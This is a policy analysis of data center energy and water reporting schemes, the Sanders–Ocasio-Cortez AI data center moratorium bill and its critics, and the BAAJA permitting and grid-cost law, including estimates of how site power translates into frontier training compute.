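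State governments have mostly started by requesting narrower information. Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires large customers seeking a grid connection to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and give details of their backup generators. Governor Ferguson's plans for Washington include reports on electricity and water. None of the prominent state measures appears to require disclosure of the number of AI chips or the identity of the companies using them.

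### The European database

The European Union has the most established scheme. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power report to a European database every year. They give the site's location, type, owner and operator, along with its electricity and water use, waste heat and renewable energy. The Commission publishes national and EU totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

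The European scheme also includes a measure of computing capacity, but it uses a benchmark written mainly for ordinary server processors. That makes it a poor guide for an AI regulator estimating what a building full of AI chips can do. The database also leaves out most of the sites where developers train frontier models, because those are in the United States.

The table sets these schemes beside the model documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

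| Reporting duty | Who files | Threshold | How often | Who can see the individual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Data center operators | 1 MW of IT capacity | Yearly | EIA, for statistical use |
| PJM registry | Utilities and other power suppliers | 50 MW of peak demand | Before a new site enters service | PJM, states, utilities and regulators |
| Beyer–Barragán bill | Operators | More than 50 MW | Yearly | The public, except for business secrets |
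| Durbin bill | Operators | 25 MW of peak demand | Yearly, with monthly totals | States or federal agencies; local governments on request |
| EU data center scheme | Owners and operators | 500 kW of IT power | Yearly | The Commission and national governments |
| EU AI Act documentation | Model developers | No site threshold | Updated as the model changes | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |

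### From megawatts to FLOP

A site's power limits how much computing it can do. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws w watts, a site with P watts has room for P / w chips. With peak speed p and utilization u as before, the time the site needs to perform F operations is

t = F × w / (P × p × u).

An H100-class chip draws about 1,400 watts on this basis, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 71,400 of them. At the peak speed and 40 percent utilization used earlier, these chips perform 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days.

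Each processor in Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation now in wide use, peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the same 16-bit precision, and 2,000 watts is a reasonable allowance for its power. The table assumes that one company uses the entire site for a single run.

| Site | H100-class chips | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s | Time on GB200s | Site's electricity in a year at full load |
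|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 714 | 11 years | 6 years | 8.8 GWh |
| 20 MW | 14,300 | 203 days | 116 days | 175 GWh |
| 50 MW | 35,700 | 81 days | 46 days | 438 GWh |
| 100 MW | 71,400 | 41 days | 23 days | 876 GWh |

EIA's 1-megawatt threshold is easily low enough to include any single site that matters for frontier training. A 50-megawatt threshold leaves out sites that could finish a frontier training run in four to seven months, within the nine months Epoch AI considers economical. It leaves out still more relevant sites if Kaplan's disclosure is a guide, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Durbin's 25-megawatt threshold falls in between. A site of that size would finish the run in about 160 days on H100s or 93 on GB200s.

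EIA's survey would also cover sites that generate all their own power, because its threshold depends on the equipment inside the building. A registry of grid customers can miss these sites. EIA already publishes the capacity and monthly output of individual power plants of 1 megawatt or more, including on-site plants at data centers, if the facility is connected to the grid. The new form would therefore add the most information about sites with no grid connection.

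### What electricity and water use reveal about training

The energy needed for a training run doesn't depend on the size of the site. Multiplying the time by the power gives

E = F × w / (p × u),

and P drops out. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh) on H100s, whether it takes 41 days at a 100-megawatt site or 81 days at a 50-megawatt one. At the larger site that is only 11 percent of a full year's 876 GWh.

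An annual total therefore can't separate training from inference. For example, two 100-megawatt sites that each average 80 megawatts over the year would both report 701 GWh. The first could serve a chatbot all year, while the second could train a model using 10²⁶ FLOP at full power for 40 days, then serve customers at an average of 77.5 megawatts for the rest of the year.

Monthly totals would help a little. The second site would use about 56 GWh in an ordinary 30-day month and 72 GWh in a month of training, nearly 30 percent more. But new servers or a popular product could raise consumption by as much.

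Hourly readings give more evidence of whether a data center is training models or running them for customers. A large training run can keep chips at a nearly constant load day and night, with abrupt drops when hardware fails or engineers stop the run. The load from inference usually falls while customers sleep. This difference is becoming a less reliable sign of training because operators can fill the quiet hours with work that isn't urgent. Reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, also consists largely of running the model to generate attempts, so much of it has the same power profile as inference.

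The clearest sign of a training run is the swings in power use as thousands of chips start and stop together, which would show up in readings taken many times a second. But a battery that smooths the load for the utility would also hide the training run from anyone watching the meter outside.

Electricity data is more useful for ruling out a large training run than for confirming one. A site that used 40 GWh in a year could have performed only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at 40 percent utilization, which is below the American thresholds. But this inference depends on knowing which chips the site used. The same 40 GWh would support about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on GB200s, or as much as 1.4 × 10²⁶ if the developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the GB200's peak speed. An official who wrongly assumed the site used H100s could therefore clear it even though it had trained a model above the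 thresholds.

Water use is a much weaker signal of how much computing a site does. Evaporative cooling uses more water when servers produce more heat, but the amount also depends heavily on the weather and the cooling design. Water use per kilowatt-hour differs about 14-fold among the large operators that Han and colleagues compared, so the same volume of water could accompany very different amounts of computing. A site with dry coolers would use almost no cooling water. Water records could still help an official discover that a large data center exists, especially if it generates its own electricity.

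### Compute and energy in the AI Act's documentation

The EU's AI Act is unusual in requiring figures for compute and energy together. Under Annex XI, a developer's technical documentation for a general-purpose model must include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers must keep this documentation up to date and provide it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

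These duties apply to models rather than data centers, so a developer that trains a model in Texas or Abu Dhabi must document it if it puts the model on the European market. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model poses systemic risk. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Businesses that build on a model receive a shorter set of documents, which leaves out compute and energy.

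If a developer reports both training compute and energy use, the AI Office can check one against the other. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold for systemic risk, and 30 GWh of electricity. On H100s at 40 percent utilization, that much compute should take about 9 GWh. The run may have been very inefficient, the energy figure may include work that the compute figure leaves out, or the developer may have understated its compute to stay below the threshold. The AI Office couldn't tell from the mismatch alone which explanation is right, but it would know what to ask the developer.

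This check has a major weakness. Annex XI allows a developer that doesn't know its model's energy consumption to estimate it from the computational resources it used. A company renting chips in someone else's building often has no access to the meter, so it may well do this. The energy figure will then agree with the compute figure even if the compute figure is wrong.

A better check needs energy and compute figures that are obtained independently. The Commission's guidelines let a developer estimate compute from the number of chips and their running time, or from the design of the model. For many language models, the second method multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of word fragments in the training data. If the developer estimated compute this way and measured energy with a meter, consistency between the two figures would be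 evidence that the compute estimate is accurate.

The measurements also have to cover the same things. One developer might count cooling, abandoned runs and the computing used to generate training data, while another counts only the chips in the final run. The act lets the Commission set common methods for measuring both quantities, which would remove much of this ambiguity.

Annex XI doesn't require the name of the data center. Without it, the AI Office can't compare the developer's energy figure with the operator's annual report, even for a site in Europe where the Commission holds both. Adding the location would be a small change to the documentation, and it would link a model to a specific data center for the first time.

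### What an overseer would still need

The most useful missing information is the number and type of AI chips at each site. An official could use it to calculate the site's peak speed, which Biden's 2023 executive order required owners of the largest clusters to report. EIA's "server metrics" might provide something close to this, depending on the questions EIA asks. The Beyer–Barragán bill could also produce the information by accident. If EPA defined "performance per watt" as peak operations per second for each watt, the operator of a site of H100s would report about 7 × 10¹¹. For a 100-megawatt site, that works out to 7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a little below the 10²⁰ at which the 2023 order required reporting. Operators would probably ask EPA to treat the figure as a business secret or to choose a measure that reveals less.

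Overseers also need to know who the tenants are, because many operators rent out their buildings. A single tenant controlling a 100-megawatt site full of H100s can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 40 days, while 20 tenants sharing the site equally would each need more than two years. PJM's registry lists the utility or power supplier responsible for the load, and the European database lists the owner and operator, but neither has to list the AI company that rents the space.

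The overseer would also need the load over time, preferably by the hour, and a statement of the workload, because even hourly readings leave doubt about whether the chips are training a model, running experiments or serving customers. The cloud provider is better placed to know, since it can see how many chips a customer has wired together and for how long, even if it can't see the model. Customer checks would therefore work better than electricity reports for identifying tenants and long training runs. The electricity data could show whether the cloud provider had left out a building.

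### Why survey answers can't be used for enforcement

EIA plans to conduct its survey under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. The law lets agencies use answers given under a promise of confidentiality only for statistical purposes, which means describing groups without identifying their members. This excludes any regulatory or law enforcement use that would affect a particular respondent. An official who knowingly discloses an identifiable answer can face up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000.

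Suppose EIA's form did include a chip count, and a company reported 70,000 H100s while telling California that it trained no frontier models. EIA couldn't share the chip count with the state's attorney general without the company's consent. A journalist couldn't get it through a freedom of information request, because the law also treats that kind of release as a prohibited use.

The restriction helps EIA measure the country's electricity demand accurately, because companies answer more honestly when nobody can use their answers against them. If EIA broke its promise to them once, companies might give less reliable information in its other surveys too.

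Published totals could still be of some use to AI policy by showing how fast computing capacity is growing in each region, or whether chips are sitting unused for lack of power, which would help settle how much local opposition slows AI. But statistical agencies withhold a total when one or two companies account for most of it, because readers could work out what those companies reported. Frontier AI is concentrated enough that EIA might have to withhold some of the most interesting figures.

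On many other forms, the EIA warns companies that it may share their individual answers with other federal agencies for official use, and it publishes much of what power plants and utilities report. Form EIA-861, a utility report to which Congress voted on December 1 to add computing sites, is one of these more open forms. A form's confidentiality rules can therefore matter more than its questions. An AI regulator would see a chip count from EIA-872 only as part of a total, but could use a simple list of sites from a more open form as grounds for an inspection.

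### Adding AI questions to energy forms

One more hour of paperwork a year for each of 1,400 respondents would cost only about $133,000 in total, at the hourly cost of $94.94 in EIA's notice. An hour is enough time to report the number and type of AI chips, the peak hourly load and the share of capacity leased to the largest tenant. Apart from the reports in Senator Bernie Sanders's moratorium bill, the American proposals do not cover AI models, so these would be the first such questions that many operators faced.

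The greater danger is that questions about training runs would turn companies against energy reporting as a whole. Even water reporting has met resistance. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made data centers report their water use to their suppliers, saying the state didn't yet understand how such rules would affect businesses and consumers. Questions about training runs concern more valuable secrets. Companies could also argue that a list of sites and their chips would help an attacker choose targets, an objection that has become more serious since Iranian drones hit data centers in the Gulf.

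EIA would have trouble defending some of the questions, too. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House budget office decides whether a federal form has practical use for the agency that issues it. A chip count passes that test easily because the number of servers and their power use are among the largest uncertainties in Smith and colleagues' estimates, and a direct count would improve forecasts of electricity demand. A question about the purpose of a training run is much harder to justify as a way to collect energy statistics, particularly to an administration that revoked the previous reporting rule for clusters.

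The chip count is worth requesting before the comment period closes in January, and energy planners have as much reason to want it as AI researchers do. Questions about tenants and training belong in AI law, because companies would then know from the start that a regulator might act on their answers.

A legislature could also leave the energy forms unchanged and require frontier developers to list the data centers they use. Its AI regulator could then compare that list with the PJM registry, under the same confidentiality rules that utility regulators follow. The comparison needs only addresses and megawatts. If the registry included a 60-megawatt site that no developer had listed, the regulator could ask its operator to name the tenant. Many such sites would be running ordinary cloud services, and the check would miss clusters below 50 megawatts or outside PJM's territory. The companies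 would still object, but mostly to the AI law, and utilities could keep using their registry if that law failed.

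## The federal moratorium bill and its AI safety condition

Unlike the energy reporting proposals, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York would stop data center construction until Congress passes laws on AI itself. In late 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a data center moratorium, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). He introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate on March 25, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same text in the House in June.

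The bill opens with 16 findings, nearly all about AI. They quote executives who expect mass unemployment. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Only one finding mentions a data center, a Meta site in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

### What the bill would stop

The bill defines an "artificial intelligence data center" as a site, or a group of connected sites under common control, that meets either of two tests. A site meets the first if its owners or tenants use it "for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". It meets the second if its capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

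A rack with two standard eight-H100 servers draws about 20 kilowatts. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 processors draws around 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so any site above 20 megawatts with current AI chips would qualify by its hardware alone. The test based on use has no minimum size, so it could cover a 19-megawatt training site, which neither of New York's thresholds would cover. However, the bill doesn't define "at scale".

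If the bill became law, it would immediately bar anyone from starting or continuing "the construction or upgrading" of such a data center. It has no exemption for projects already under way, so work on half-finished buildings would have to stop.

The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either, and its effect on AI depends heavily on what the word covers. The bill's definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones might count as an upgrade. Computing capacity at American sites would then stay roughly fixed. If courts decided that upgrading meant only enlarging buildings or power connections, operators could keep installing better chips and finish training runs several times faster.

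Data centers already in operation could keep running under either reading. The bill doesn't restrict training, so a company could start training a frontier model in an existing data center the day after the moratorium began.

### What would end the moratorium

The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws on three subjects.

| Subject | What the laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| AI products | The federal government reviews and approves them before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
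| Workers | Policies prevent AI from displacing jobs, and the public shares in the wealth of AI companies |
| Data centers built or upgraded afterward | They don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment; affected communities can reject them; they receive no subsidies; they create union jobs |

US law applies the "safe and effective" standard to new drugs. A company can't sell a new drug until regulators approve it, and the first condition would put AI developers in the same position. None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York or the EU requires approval before sale. The bill doesn't define an AI product, so a spelling checker might need approval just as a frontier model would.

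Approval before release also comes late for some of the risks that concern compute governance. A company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without applying to release it. During that time, thieves could steal its weights or the company could lose control of it.

Some of the other conditions are hard to meet as written. In the Texas modeling, household rates rose somewhat even when developers built their own gas plants and paid for all the new transmission. No known policy can guarantee that AI won't displace jobs.

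The moratorium ends only when Congress "expressly terminates" it, so courts wouldn't have to decide whether a new law meets the bill's conditions. Congress would decide that itself. It could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, since one Congress can't bind the next.

No individual company could satisfy the conditions. A developer with excellent safety practices would wait as long as a careless one, so the bill gives neither a reason to improve.

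### Inspections, public reports and chip exports

The Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each AI data center. The report would cover water, energy, greenhouse gas emissions, air quality at the fence line, wastewater and heat, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, jobs, financing, land and utility agreements, and a certification that the site had received no subsidies. Nobody would have to report the number of chips, their computing speed, the tenants or any training run, although the department could add to the required items.

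The department could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites to get information "relating to the moratorium", and it could learn more this way than from the reports. Whether the moratorium covers a site can depend on what the site does, so an inspector could reasonably ask whether the chips were training models and for whom. If "upgrading" includes installing new chips, the department would also need an inventory of the old ones. Both kinds of information would be useful to an AI regulator, but the department would collect them only if inspectors chose to ask.

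The text sets no penalty for building anyway. The government would presumably have to ask a court to stop the work.

The last part of the bill would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the moratorium. The ban would cover equipment for AI data centers or for training or running AI models at scale. Even the EU's AI Act would fall short, since it doesn't require approval before release or union jobs at data centers. The ban would therefore apply at first to nearly every country, including close allies. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the ban as a way to stop a global race to build an AI "that destroys the planet".

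### Where the bill stands

Neither version had left committee by the end of August. LegiScan's tracking pages, both titled *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), list no cosponsors for the Senate bill and 15 sponsors, all Democrats, for the House bill. Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that the House Energy and Commerce Committee was preparing in July to vote on data center energy legislation, and that a moratorium was "not on the table".

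Support for a moratorium has grown since Democrats won both chambers in November. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, that committee's senior Democrat and potential next chair, had already threatened a national moratorium if his party took the House (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026). The week after the election, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley urged his party to act on data centers before it lost control of the Senate, and his plans included a moratorium (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (News From The States, 2026) reported a similar call on November 17 from leading and incoming House Democrats.

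Senators who support a moratorium may not support this bill. Hawley, for example, could want a pause because of electricity costs and have no interest in federal approval of AI products. The sponsors will also have to reintroduce the bill in January. They would then need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

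### The case for tying construction to AI law

Sanders mainly argues that AI is moving faster than Congress. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Congress "has done virtually nothing to control AI and robotics", and his office describes the bill as a way to give democracy "a chance to catch up". Legislation on this scale is slow. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from draft to law in force, and its duties on general-purpose models applied a year after that.

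The moratorium would slow frontier AI only gradually, because algorithms would keep improving and companies could move chips from experiments to training. Congress would have to keep it in place for years before it had much effect.

Supporters also see the halt as leverage. In Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), Aaron Regunberg calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to put AI under democratic control. An AI company that dislikes a safety bill currently gets its way when Congress does nothing, and Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, writes that the industry has spent more than $185 million to keep it that way. Under a moratorium, each month of inaction would delay the company's new capacity, so it might accept a safety law it would otherwise fight.

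A Congress able to pass the moratorium might not be able to pass the safety law directly, because the safety law is harder to pass. A halt takes a few pages and is easy to explain to the 70 percent of Americans who oppose an AI data center in their area. A safety law needs an agency, tests and definitions, and lobbyists can weaken each of them.

Another weakness in this leverage is that companies would prefer a plain repeal of the moratorium to one with safety rules attached, so the strategy works only if a plain repeal is harder to pass. Forty-one senators or a president could block a plain repeal, provided they still cared about AI safety after the first layoffs at construction sites.

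Kai Williams argues in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* that a moratorium could also unite people who oppose AI for different reasons. Residents would get a break from construction, while advocates for AI safety, children and workers would gain bargaining power over later laws.

Williams doubts that the alliance would last, because people who have stopped a local project may lose interest in wider questions about AI. The moratorium would make this more likely by giving neighbors what they want on the first day, while safety advocates would get only a promise that depended on the neighbors staying involved.

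### Objections to this draft

Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the digital rights group Public Knowledge, shares many of Sanders's worries about AI but opposes the bill. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Purser calls its conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and argues that one unwieldy solution to many problems makes Congress less likely to solve any of them.

A defender could answer that the mixture holds the alliance together, since a union has little reason to support a halt that ends as soon as the government starts testing models. A reader commenting below Purser's essay similarly suggests that people who joined over the environment or jobs may listen to warnings about AI risk if the same bill also addresses their own concerns.

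Even so, combining safety with other conditions weakens the bill's leverage on safety. Suppose the industry gave in on safety and Congress passed a strong approval law. Unless Congress chose to end the halt anyway, companies still couldn't build, because the conditions on jobs, wealth, utility bills and climate would remain. They would have gained nothing from the compromise, and a plain repeal would appeal to them more than before.

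Purser also objects to the definition of an AI data center. AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, and ordinary cloud facilities also have dense racks and large power connections. A large site built for banks or online shops could therefore fall under a moratorium meant for AI. The definition is easy to fix, for example by counting AI chips.

Another complaint about the export ban is that a country could test frontier models more strictly than the United States does and still lose access to American chips because it subsidizes data centers. Congress could fix this by comparing only safety laws. Purser warns that long-lasting export controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips. That objection is harder to address by redrafting the bill, but it applies equally to the "aggressive chip export controls" that Purser suggests as an alternative.

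Purser suspects that the bill is really about local construction, and notes that Sanders's statement began with the environment and electricity costs and mentioned AI safety last. The bill's findings suggest otherwise, but its reporting requirements support Purser's reading better, since none of the 11 required items is about AI models.

### Objections to any construction halt

Purser calls a moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it would slow AI indirectly, by regulating buildings in order to limit compute. Many countries can supply most of what a data center needs (land, power, cooling, fiber and chips), unlike the rare materials that nuclear weapons programs depend on. Purser expects construction to move abroad, as it did from Singapore to nearby countries.

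This objection is decisive against a halt that doesn't restrict exports. It is weaker against the Sanders bill, because the United States could block many chip shipments to other countries, while Singapore couldn't stop chips from going to Malaysia. Blocking those shipments would impose a sudden embargo on allies, and it wouldn't affect Chinese chips or hardware already in foreign data centers.

The environmental scholar Holly Buck makes a left-wing case against moratoria in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, arguing that they would probably worsen the concentration of wealth they are meant to stop. Any moratorium that spared existing data centers would favor the companies that own them, as a shortage of sites generally does, while closing working data centers would disrupt hospitals and banks.

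Buck also warns against sending environmental burdens to places with weaker protections, in a passage quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. In *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, Buck proposes utility-style regulation of AI and a public jobs program for workers it displaces.

Astra Taylor, an organizer who co-wrote a reply to Buck in the Guardian, likes the idea of democratic governance but told Democracy Now! that "you need to have leverage" to get it. Taylor sees data centers as chokepoints where people without access to the president or money for lobbying can still stop something. Buck and Taylor largely agree on the goal, so their dispute is about what would happen politically. Taylor's argument is stronger if the industry can block public utility regulation indefinitely while construction continues, and Buck's is stronger if a moratorium would mainly drive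 construction elsewhere.

Construction workers would bear part of the cost of any pause. An organizer of Portland's moratorium campaign says on the Democratic Socialists of America podcast *DSA v Data Centers* that it would be "ridiculous" to tell building-union members they had an obligation not to work. The bill's promise of union jobs applies only to sites built or upgraded after the moratorium, so it wouldn't help those workers while construction was stopped.

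Critics also ask what a pause would accomplish by itself. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago and potential presidential candidate, told Axios, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that officials have to use the time to gather data, make projects more transparent, and bring legislators, companies, and residents together.

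The Sanders bill does better on this point than most local moratoria. Its quarterly reports would supply much of the data that Brookings wants, and its conditions at least outline what should follow. But Brookings and Emanuel are concerned with electricity, community agreements and other effects of the buildings, so a town could do everything Brookings recommends without learning anything more about the models.

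Purser's alternatives concern the models directly. Congress could create an AI safety institute with the power to evaluate frontier models, or protect employees who report dangers. It could pass any of these measures on its own, without halting construction, so the case for the halt rests on the claim that Congress won't pass them without pressure.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, support local debate about data centers but worry that it draws attention away from the wealth and political power of AI companies. Purser fears that the bill could turn AI safety into a partisan cause.

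### A version aimed at frontier risk

A bill designed mainly to reduce the risks of frontier models would also allow construction in exchange for safety, but most of its details would be different.

| | Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill | Version aimed at frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a covered site | Use "at scale", or 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | Combined peak speed of the AI chips, including linked sites |
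| What stops | Construction and undefined "upgrading" | Adding AI chips above a set capacity, in new or old buildings |
| What ends the halt | Congress passes laws on AI approval, jobs and data centers | Each developer meets safety requirements set by law |
| When officials review a model | Before release | Before a large training run and before internal use |
| What companies report | Environmental, financial and labor data | Chips, tenants and large training runs |
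| Countries that can receive chips | Those with comparable laws on all three subjects | Those with comparable safety rules |
| Penalties | None | Fines and court orders |

The capacity limit could follow from the size of training run that officials want to catch. For a site to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months (2.3 × 10⁷ seconds) at 40 percent utilization, its chips need a peak speed of about

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 2.3 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

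That takes roughly 11,000 H100s drawing 15 megawatts, or 4,300 GB200 processors drawing less than 9 megawatts. The 20-megawatt figure in the Sanders bill is therefore about right for older chips but too high for newer ones. Since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, even the limit on speed might have to be lower.

A low limit would also cover many companies that only run finished models for customers. They could get quick approval if they registered their chips and tenants and agreed to report any large training run. Confidential reports to an AI regulator would suit this purpose better than the Energy Department's public website.

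If each developer could end its own halt by meeting a safety standard, the moratorium would become a licensing system. Companies would have a reason to compete on safety, and Congress wouldn't need to pass a second law to restart construction. But the first law would have to define adequate safety, which the Sanders bill postpones. A modest first version could require outside evaluations and protection against theft of model weights, and the regulator could tighten the standards later.

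This version would lose many of the original bill's supporters, since a registered and supervised cluster can still disturb its neighbors with noise. Congress could protect residents by putting rules on utility bills, noise and water in a separate part of the law that applied to every large data center. A safety agreement would then settle only the safety part, and residents would keep their protections when construction resumed.

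Sanders has since proposed more direct limits on AI. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that these advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and that some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders again called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

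A pause on AI development would apply in existing data centers, which the moratorium does not cover. To enforce it, the new department would need information about clusters, tenants and training runs that energy reports leave out. The moratorium bill's inspectors could gather some of that information, but only if Congress told them to.

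## What Congress has passed in response

While the Sanders moratorium sat in committee, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which makes it easier to build the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that data centers need. It also requires large data centers to pay more of the cost of serving them. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the bill on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. President Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

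### Environmental reviews and lawsuits

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Most data centers stand on private land and need little federal approval, so NEPA seldom delays the building itself. It matters more for the gas pipeline or long-distance power line that supplies the site.

BAAJA exempts more projects from environmental review, sets deadlines for agencies, and lets a state's or tribe's review replace the federal one, according to Bookbinder's legal memo opposing the bill, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026). Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures. The law also changes how opponents can challenge a review in court.

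| | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone the decision harms | Only those who commented during the public comment period |
| Where the case starts | Federal district court | Federal court of appeals |
| If the review is flawed | The court could cancel the approval | The court can only return the review to the agency, and the approval stays in effect |

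Bookbinder concedes that 150 days is enough for groups that took part in the review, since they already try to sue quickly. The last change matters most, because a group that wins its case can no longer stop construction. In a second memo, *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, Bookbinder (2026) argues that agencies will put little effort into reviews if a bad one has no consequences for the project. The law extends a trend of weakening these lawsuits, since the Supreme Court had already told judges in 2025 to defer heavily to agencies on NEPA.

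People fighting a data center therefore keep their influence over zoning but lose a way to block its pipeline or power line. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls power the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure. If that is right, the law will eventually let compute grow faster and leave AI regulators less time to prepare. The effect will be slow because a new transmission line often takes years to build even after approval, so the frontier models of 2027 will run almost entirely on power that would have been available without the law.

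### Who pays for the grid

Utilities commonly divide transmission costs among all their customers according to each one's share of peak demand. Suppose a data center that accounts for a tenth of peak demand needs a $200 million upgrade. Under this method, the data center would pay $20 million and the other customers would pay $180 million, unless regulators assigned the whole cost to the data center.

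BAAJA directs FERC, the federal energy regulator, to move toward the second approach for large data centers. Edwards (2026) reports in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that the law could raise about $55 billion from these data centers for transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than current policy. The estimate comes from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who co-wrote the bill, and relies on a report by the consultancy Grid Strategies.

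The extra $35 billion is worth about $3.5 billion a year. Households buy roughly 40 percent of the electricity that doesn't go to data centers, and there are about 130 million of them. If other customers shared the savings in proportion to their use, the average household would save

$3.5 billion × 0.4 / 130 million ≈ $11 a year.

*BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (Kircher and Cha, 2026), by two academics who opposed the bill, cites estimates by Resources for the Future and Rhodium Group that the whole law would cut residential bills by $3 to $6 a month, though not for years. If those estimates are right, most of the savings would have to come from other parts of the law, such as those that would bring customers cheaper power over new lines.

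Kircher and Cha also point out that transmission makes up only about 15 percent of a retail electricity bill. The law gives FERC firm instructions and deadlines for transmission, but for other costs it mostly describes steps that states may take. This leaves the high cost of generating capacity in regions such as PJM's largely to the states. Customers who heat their homes with gas get no protection if data centers push up the price of gas.

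The two authors warn that higher grid charges may also encourage developers to install their own gas turbines, which the law would not prevent. An AI regulator would then face more sites where no utility meters the computing load.

### What utilities must report

Utilities will have to report their electricity sales to data centers as a separate category, according to Edwards's description of a fact sheet from Heinrich. They will report the figures on Form EIA-861, which is more open to the public than the proposed federal survey of data centers. Utilities already use that form to report customer counts, sales and revenue for each class of customer, such as residential and industrial. If they report the same figures for data centers, anyone could calculate the average price that a utility's data centers pay.

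The form could also reveal the size of individual sites. If a rural cooperative reported one data center customer and 876 gigawatt-hours of annual data center sales, that site's average load would be 100 megawatts. A large utility's total would combine dozens of sites, and neither report would identify the chips or the AI company using them. The form would still modestly improve oversight, which Congress probably would not have done without the dispute over electricity bills.

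### The House ratepayer bill

BAAJA's cost rules are stricter than those in the Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House had passed 417 to 3 on September 16. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, sponsored that bill, which would make state utility regulators consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the new power and transmission they need. States could reject the standard after considering it, and those with comparable policies could get an exemption, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*.

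Evans said the bill would codify the pledge that technology companies made to President Trump in March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. TechRadar notes that the pledge was voluntary and gave little detail on what its signatories would pay for. An earlier draft of the bill could have covered any customer with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts. Technology companies had argued for equal treatment with other large power users, but the House committee limited the bill to data centers, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Google and Microsoft backed the bill.

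Heinrich blocked the bill in the Senate the next day because it didn't go far enough, and proposed an alternative (CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). Less than two weeks later, he and the other three senators introduced BAAJA. By blocking the bill, he turned a federal recommendation into a binding rule, at least for transmission.

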